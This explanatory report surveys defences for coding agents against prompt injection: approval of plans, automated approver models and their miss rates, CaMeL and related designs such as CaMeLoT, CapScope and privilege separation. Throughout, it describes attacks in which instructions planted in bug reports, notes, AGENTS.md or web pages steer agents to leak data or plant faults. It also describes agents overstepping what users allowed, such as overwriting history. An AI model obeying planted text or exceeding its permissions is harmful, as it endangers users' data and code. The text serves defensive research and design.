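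This is the best argument for asking people to make fewer, larger decisions. Suppose the repair to the library's fines takes 60 commands. Sixty approval requests would interrupt the developer all afternoon, and most would mean little out of context. A single plan describes the purpose of the work, arrives before the developer is tired, and concerns things he knows about, such as when the library closes. A sandbox also helps by making many requests unnecessary. Anthropic reported an 84% reduction.

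However, none of these studies measured how often people catch a dangerous step in a plan. The 39% rejection rate shows that users engage with plans, but most of those rejections could concern design or scope. Approving plans could also become routine if an agent presented one for every trivial change, and under an auto-approval timer the user might never see the plan.

### What a plan leaves out

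A short plan takes less attention to review because it omits details, but the reviewer needs some of them. If the plan for the library includes the step "Recalculate existing fines", the developer can't tell whether the agent will use a test copy or the live records, whether it will save the old amounts, or what will happen to readers who have already paid. He may approve the step because its goal is sensible, and the agent may then carry it out in a harmful way.

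People who write plans have the same difficulty. A developer in the study by Park and colleagues explained that a plan can't hold all of his intent, so the agent guesses the rest, and he discovers the guesses only when he reviews the result. An interviewee in the study by Dhanorkar and colleagues said, "If you provide a high level plan, you get high level code."

Adding every detail would bring the fatigue back. Few people would read a 70-step plan closely, and many of its steps would be guesses because the agent hasn't run the code. A better plan would summarize routine work and give details about consequences. For the library, it could specify that the agent will edit two files, run the tests on a copy of the database, and change no live records. The developer could check those three statements in a few seconds, and the harness could enforce at least the limits on files and database access.

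If the live records need to change, the agent could send a second request once it knows which ones. It might report that 212 fines will fall and none will rise, and attach a list. Many developers seem to want this kind of pause. In the survey by Wu and colleagues, 65% wanted the agent to check in before changing critical, production or security-sensitive code. The researchers also propose that approval requests preview an action's effects. They present the benefit as a hypothesis to test, but it is promising because people who read diffs checked more closely.

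### Letting a model approve

Some of the remaining requests can go to a model instead of a person. In Anthropic's auto mode, a second model checks the agent's actions. Anthropic made this mode the default for new Claude Code sessions on several of its subscriptions in August 2026, and in October it announced that it would do the same in most of its Claude apps.

Anthropic described the design in March. Reading files and editing those inside the project go ahead without a check, because they either change nothing or leave changes that a person can review later. Most other actions, including shell commands, go to the second model, which works in two stages:

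1. It gives a quick yes or no, with instructions to block if in doubt. This stage wrongly stopped 8.5% of harmless actions in Anthropic's tests.
2. If the answer was to block, it considers the same action again and reasons at length before deciding. This cut the wrongly blocked share to 0.4%, but let more dangerous actions through.

The approver receives the user's messages and the agent's proposed actions. It doesn't receive the agent's explanations, which might sway it toward a bad decision, or the web pages and files the agent has read, which might contain planted instructions. As a result, it sometimes can't determine where a detail came from. If the agent proposes to cancel a particular job, for example, the approver may have no way to check whether the agent looked up the job's name or guessed it.

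When the approver blocks something, the agent looks for a safer way to continue. After three blocks in a row or 20 in a session, a person has to step in. Anthropic has published several error rates:

| What Anthropic tested | Result |
|---|---|
| 10,000 real actions by agents working for its staff | Blocked 0.4% of harmless actions |
| 52 real actions that went beyond what the user had allowed | Missed 17% |
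| 1,000 artificial attempts to send data out | Missed 5.7% |
| The dangerous commands from the study of 1,053 testers | Missed 11% |
| Artificial attacks from the safety company Apollo Research, after improvements | Missed 7% |

The 17% miss rate is the most relevant to ordinary overreach, but it comes from a small sample with only about nine missed actions, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 9% to 30%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the approver recognised that the action was dangerous but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to it. For instance, a user who writes "Clean up the PR" (pull request) hasn't agreed to let the agent overwrite the project's history.

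A good plan might reduce such errors, because the approver could compare an action with a user-approved list of what the agent may change, which is more exact than a casual phrase. Anthropic hasn't reported a test of this.

Auto mode did much worse in an outside stress test of 128 scenarios, where it failed to block 81% of overreaching actions, according to *Can Claude Code's Auto Mode Replace Human Review?*, besthub.dev's summary of the experiment.

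The approver blocked 89% of the dangerous commands in its own study, far more than the testers did. It stopped 800 commands that a tester had approved, while testers stopped only six that it had allowed. Its performance also didn't decline in long sessions.

Anthropic also looked at real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for appeared in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. This supports the experiment's result but is weaker evidence, because users chose their own mode and may have given the agent different work in each. Another limitation is that a model graded the harm.

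OpenAI's Codex has a similar feature called Auto-review. In tests that Anthropic commissioned in July 2026, 5.83% of prompt injection attacks succeeded against GPT-5.6 Sol with Auto-review on, compared with 19.03% when the agent had full access and no reviewer. The tests covered only planted instructions, not cases where the agent exceeds its instructions on its own. OpenAI released a new version of Auto-review shortly afterwards.

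An automatic approver is a clear improvement for people who approve requests without reading them or have turned the checks off. Anthropic conceded in March that it was arguably a step backwards for people who read every request carefully. In August the company still advised people to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

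## The CaMeL proposal: fixing the plan before untrusted text is read

When Rehberger tested Jules, its planning agent read a stranger's bug report before it had a plan, so the report could determine what the agent did next. In CaMeL, a research system, a model writes the whole plan as a program, using only the user's request, before any model reads outside text. An instruction planted in that text can then change the data the program handles, but it can't add a step.

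Debenedetti and colleagues proposed CaMeL in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (2025), a paper from Google DeepMind. Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues (2026), in *CaMeLoT*, describe how its parts work together:

- The planner is a language model that turns the user's request into a program in a restricted form of Python. It never sees what the program's commands return.
- The quarantined model reads untrusted text and answers questions about it, such as which email address a message contains. It has no tools, so it can't act on what it reads.
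- The interpreter is ordinary software that runs the program and calls the tools. It records where each value came from and who may read it. Before each tool call, it checks these records against a policy, a short rule that allows or refuses the call.

### Why two models aren't enough

Willison (2025), in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, describes a flaw that the CaMeL paper found in the two-model split he proposed in 2023. Suppose a user asks an assistant to send Bob the document he asked for, and Bob's address is in some meeting notes. The planner correctly lists the steps: find the notes, extract the address, fetch the document and send it. But an attacker who can add text to the notes may get the quarantined model to return a different address. The assistant then follows the plan exactly and sends the document to the attacker.

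CaMeL's interpreter can prevent this because it tracks that the address came from the notes. If a policy allows email only to trusted recipients, the interpreter can stop the message or ask the user about the unfamiliar address. Willison called CaMeL the first defence he had seen that claimed to provide strong guarantees against prompt injection.

### The library's bug as a program

The CaMeL researchers didn't test it on coding, and *The Attack and Defense Landscape of Agentic AI* (2026), a survey, suggests tracking untrusted data as a future defence for coding agents. The library's website, which fines people for days when the library is closed, shows how it might work. Suppose the developer writes, "Fix bug report 412. The fault is in fines.py. Run the tests and open a pull request if they pass." The planner might produce this:

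```
report = read_bug_report(412)
code   = read_file("fines.py")
fixed  = ask_quarantined_model("Correct the reported fault", report, code)
write_file("fines.py", fixed)
result = run_tests()
if result.passed:
    open_pull_request("Correct overdue fines")
```

CaMeLoT, an extension of CaMeL, ranks the origins of values from most to least trusted: text in the program, the user's input, output from outside tools, and answers from the quarantined model. A value that depends on several others takes the least trusted origin among them. Here the file name "fines.py" is trusted, the bug report is untrusted, and the corrected code has the lowest rank because the quarantined model wrote it.

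If an outsider has planted instructions in the report, the result depends on what they ask for:

| Aim of the planted instruction | Result |
|---|---|
| Send a password file to a website | Fails, because no step reads that file or contacts a website |
| Change the payments module as well | Fails, because the program writes only to fines.py |
| Open the pull request without running the tests | Fails, because the program always runs them first |
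| Give false closing days | May succeed, so that the new code charges the wrong fines |
| Hide a fault in the corrected code | May succeed, because writing that code is part of the plan |
| Add code that sends data out when it runs | May succeed, because the tests run the code |

The last row matters most for a coding agent. CaMeL controls which tools the agent calls, but not what the project's code does when the tests run it, so it can't replace the sandbox's limits.

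Every fix for a reported bug depends on the report, so a policy that blocked any code depending on an outsider's text would block the whole job. It makes more sense to allow the change inside the sandbox and have a person review the pull request. The interpreter's records could show the reviewer which changes depended on text from outsiders.

Private data can also leak in less obvious ways. *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (2026) uses computer-checked proofs to examine designs like CaMeL's. One proof shows that an attacker can learn private information by seeing the contents of refused requests, but that seeing only the name of the refused tool is harmless. Data can also leak when a program chooses between two actions based on private data. For example, it might give a pull request one of two titles depending on whether a private file mentions a certain customer. Both titles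 are trusted text from the program, but the choice between them reveals whether the file mentions that customer. To prevent this, the interpreter has to track what influenced each choice as well as where each value came from. *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) models such tracking mathematically and proves a theorem about which inputs can affect which outputs.

### Checking the program before it runs

Because the plan is a program, other software can check it before the agent does anything. CaMeLoT converts the program into a map of every path it could take and checks each path against a set of rules. A rule for the library might be:

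A[¬open_pull_request U run_tests]

Before the planner's program runs, CaMeLoT checks every path through it against rules such as "the agent opens no pull request until it has run the tests." If a path breaks the rule, CaMeLoT sends the planner a description of that path and requests a corrected program. CaMeL alone would detect the problem only when it reached the forbidden action, after doing all the earlier work. CaMeLoT simplifies loops to keep the check manageable, so it may reject some safe plans.

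A check like this covers every branch of a plan, while a person reading the plan might miss some. But the check can enforce only written rules, so it wouldn't catch a plan that didn't account for public holidays.

### The plan-then-execute pattern

A simpler method is to fix a list of actions instead of a program. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues, 2025) calls this plan-then-execute. If a user asks an assistant to send today's schedule to his boss, the assistant commits to two actions before reading anything: open today's calendar, and send an email to the boss's address. A planted instruction in a calendar entry can't add a third action or change the recipient, but it can change the email's text in any way.

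This pattern is easier to build than CaMeL because it needs no special interpreter. However, the protection depends on how specific the listed actions are. "Write to fines.py" limits an agent closely, but coding agents do much of their work through shell commands, and "run a shell command" barely limits an agent that chooses the command after reading untrusted text.

Beurer-Kellner and colleagues don't apply plan-then-execute to their example of a software engineering agent. In the safest design they consider, a quarantined model converts outside code and documentation into a strictly formatted list of functions, with names limited to, for example, 30 characters. The coding agent receives only this list. A planted instruction is unlikely to get through the conversion, but the agent also loses the explanations and examples that make documentation useful.

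### Security and lost work

The main test of CaMeL is AgentDojo, a benchmark of simulated tasks such as paying bills and handling email. The CaMeL paper said the system effectively solved the benchmark. *SecureClaw* (2026), which proposes a competing defence, reports a new run of CaMeL's published code:

| | CaMeL | SecureClaw |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks completed without an attack | 29 of 97 (30%) | 59 of 97 (61%) |
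| Tasks completed during an attack | 195 of 629 (31%) | 356 of 629 (57%) |

None of the 629 attacks succeeded against CaMeL. How much CaMeL reduces task completion is less certain. The SecureClaw researchers had to adapt CaMeL's code to run it, and they had an interest in their own system doing well. *AgentDyn* (Li, Wen and colleagues, 2026) describes CaMeL's success rate on the same benchmark as still high. The choice of model may also matter, since the planner has to write a working program without seeing any data.

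AgentDojo also suits CaMeL. Its tasks take an average of 3.5 steps, and only 6 of the 97 require the agent to change its plan along the way. Li and colleagues therefore wrote 60 tasks that all do, 20 of them about managing projects on GitHub. They tested several defences, including DRIFT, which also begins with a plan based on the user's request but lets a model approve changes to it later:

| Tasks completed without an attack | No defence | CaMeL | DRIFT |
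|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 53% | 0% | 30% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 52% | 0% | 37% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.5 | 60% | 0% | 33% |

Attacks succeeded in 12% to 38% of cases with no defence and in 1% to 3% with DRIFT. None succeeded against CaMeL, but it also completed none of the tasks, so that result means little. The benchmark is deliberately hard for agents with fixed plans. Every task requires the agent to follow a helpful instruction from a third party, such as a request to log in first. Li and colleagues also told the agents not to ask the user for confirmation.

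### Planning before the first error message

Debugging poses the same problem. *Architecting Secure AI Agents* (Xiang, Zagieboylo and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a request to run a project's tests and fix the failures. One failure might come from an off-by-one error, and another from two processes that interfere with each other. Each needs a different repair, and each repair can cause new failures, so nobody can write the detailed steps before seeing the first error message.

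The library program worked because the developer already knew which file contained the fault. If the fault were in the calendar module instead, the program would change the wrong file, the tests might fail, and the program would end because it has no step for opening another file. To name the right file in advance every time, the developer would have to do much of the debugging first.

The planner could try to prepare for every possibility. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026) applies this approach to agents that operate a computer by looking at its screen. Their plans averaged 213 lines and 40 branches, compared with 52 lines and 4 branches for CaMeL's plans on AgentDojo. In a given run, roughly half of the plan was unused fallbacks. The agents kept up to 57% of the performance that leading models achieve without this protection.

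That result is better than many people might have expected, but screens are more predictable than bugs. A planner can guess that a website may show a cookie notice, but Xiang and colleagues doubt it could list every error that might come up in debugging.

Branches also give attackers a new target. CaMeL prevents an attacker from adding a branch to the plan, but Foerster and colleagues found that false information could still send an agent down an existing one. In one attack, a fake cookie notice inside an advertisement led the agent to a site the attacker controlled.

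### Passing on facts but not text

Xiang and colleagues conclude that a useful agent has to revise its plan as it works. It is difficult to use outside information in the new plan without giving an outsider control over it.

Jacob, Alghamdi and colleagues (2025), in *Preventing Prompt Injection with Type-Directed Privilege Separation*, do this by restricting the form of the information. Their bug-fixing agent works in stages:

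1. A quarantined agent reads the bug report and explores a copy of the project. It may pass on only numbers and choices from fixed lists, such as the type of bug, the numbers of the suspect files, and the relevant lines.
2. A planning agent receives those facts and a clean copy of the project. It writes three possible plans in ordinary language.
3. A judge that has seen the bug report compares the plans and returns only the number of the best one.
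4. Another agent receives the facts and the chosen plan, and fixes the bug in a clean copy of the project. It never sees the report.

In the library example, the quarantined agent could report that lines 40 to 52 of the fines module probably contain a faulty condition, but it couldn't relay the sentence "The library was closed on Sunday" or a planted instruction.

Jacob and colleagues tested the design with GPT-5.2 on 180 real bugs. The defence reduced the success rate of instructions planted in the bug reports from 98.9% to zero. It also reduced the share of bugs the agent fixed from 68.3% to 45.0%, a drop of about a third, which the researchers attribute to the loss of explanations in the reports.

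The guarantee covers only the bug report. The agent that makes the repair still reads the project's files, so it could follow an instruction planted in a source comment or a library. An attacker could also write a misleading report that directs the agent to the wrong lines, which would waste its time but wouldn't give it new instructions.

*Kaer* (2026) applies a similar restriction to plans that change during the work. It starts with a minimal plan and revises it only when part of the task fails. The agent that failed can report the reason only by choosing from a predefined list of failure conditions. For a coding agent, the list might include "file missing" and "permission denied". A short list is safer, but the agent can't use it to report an unexpected error, which is often what a programmer most needs to know.

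### Separate permissions for each agent

Another approach lets agents read untrusted text and change their plans, but limits what each agent can do. *Authority Is Not a String* (Bouras, Dai and Mechtaev, 2026) presents CapScope, a system of this kind for coding agents.

Before any agent reads the project's contents, a model uses the user's request and the names of the project's files to predict which files and commands the task will need. The harness limits the whole task to these. A coordinating agent then divides the work among a runner that runs the tests, a patcher that edits the code, and a verifier that reruns the tests. Each receives only part of the task's permissions, and the harness checks every tool call against them.

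Suppose a malicious test prints an instruction to replace a security key in the source code. The runner reads the instruction and may try to follow it, but it isn't allowed to edit source files. The patcher can edit them but hasn't read the instruction. A single policy for the whole task would have to allow edits so that the patcher could work, and would therefore also allow the runner to make them.

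The researchers planted instructions in five places, including documentation, source comments and test output, and ran 75 trials with each type of policy:

| Policy | Planted action carried out | Bug repaired | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| No restrictions | 47 of 75 | 72 of 75 | 145 seconds |
| General list of forbidden actions | 46 of 75 | 70 of 75 | 140 seconds |
| One policy written for the task | 33 of 75 | 68 of 75 | 194 seconds |
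| CapScope | 3 of 75 | 68 of 75 | 316 seconds |

The list of forbidden actions made almost no difference because the planted actions looked like normal project work. With CapScope, the model still attempted the planted action in 34 trials, so most of the protection came from the harness rather than the model's judgment.

All three successful attacks came through AGENTS.md, a file of project instructions that the coordinating agent loads automatically. Text planted there can influence how that agent divides the work and which permissions it requests for the other agents. Those permissions can't exceed the limit for the whole task, but an attack may succeed within that limit.

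CapScope kept far more of the agent's usefulness than the design by Jacob and colleagues, though the two tests aren't directly comparable. Bouras and colleagues tested CapScope with one model, Qwen3.5-Flash, on five small Python projects with one bug each. Large changes would probably need permissions that the first prediction didn't include. Even in these small projects, two of CapScope's seven failures occurred because it hadn't allowed the necessary edit. Like CaMeL, CapScope needs a sandbox, partly because some permitted commands can read files outside an agent's assigned folders.

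Dividing work among agents can also weaken CaMeL. In *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) built a system of three agents, each protected by CaMeL. A coordinating agent obtained data containing a planted instruction and included it in a request to a messaging agent. The messaging agent's planner treated the whole request as coming from its user and sent private data to an outsider.

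The researchers fixed this by sending instructions and untrusted data through separate channels, so that the second planner sees only the instructions. On a multi-agent version of AgentDojo, attacks succeeded in 12.9% of cases without CaMeL, 0.2% with CaMeL on each agent, and 0.0% with the separate channels. The fix reduced the number of completed tasks, but the drop was smaller with stronger models.

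### Asking for one more permission

When an agent needs something its permissions don't cover, CapScope can ask the user for a single additional permission, such as editing the calendar module. The agent can't approve its own request. Bouras and colleagues switched this feature off in their tests, so they don't know how often it would interrupt people or how well people would answer. They suggest it could save time during an attack, because a user could end the agent's repeated attempts with one refusal.

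The harness should write the request itself, since the agent's explanation might repeat planted text. Similarly, Xiang and colleagues recommend that a model reviewing changes to a plan see a structured description of each change, not the web page or error message that prompted it.

Some requests are still hard to judge, such as a request to run a program that a bug report recommends for reproducing the bug. Xiang and colleagues point out that human developers also follow such instructions without checking them. A fixed rule against running unknown programs from the internet would be safer than asking each time.

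The CaMeL paper lists approval fatigue among the system's limitations, along with the work of writing and maintaining policies. In *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy*, Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues (2026) measure the share of consequential actions an agent can take without approval while still obeying its security policy. They found that taking the policy into account while planning let an agent do more on its own without completing fewer tasks. A coding agent might, for instance, install its packages and run the existing tests before it opens the bug report. Those actions wouldn't depend on a stranger's text, which would otherwise be a reason to require a person's approval.
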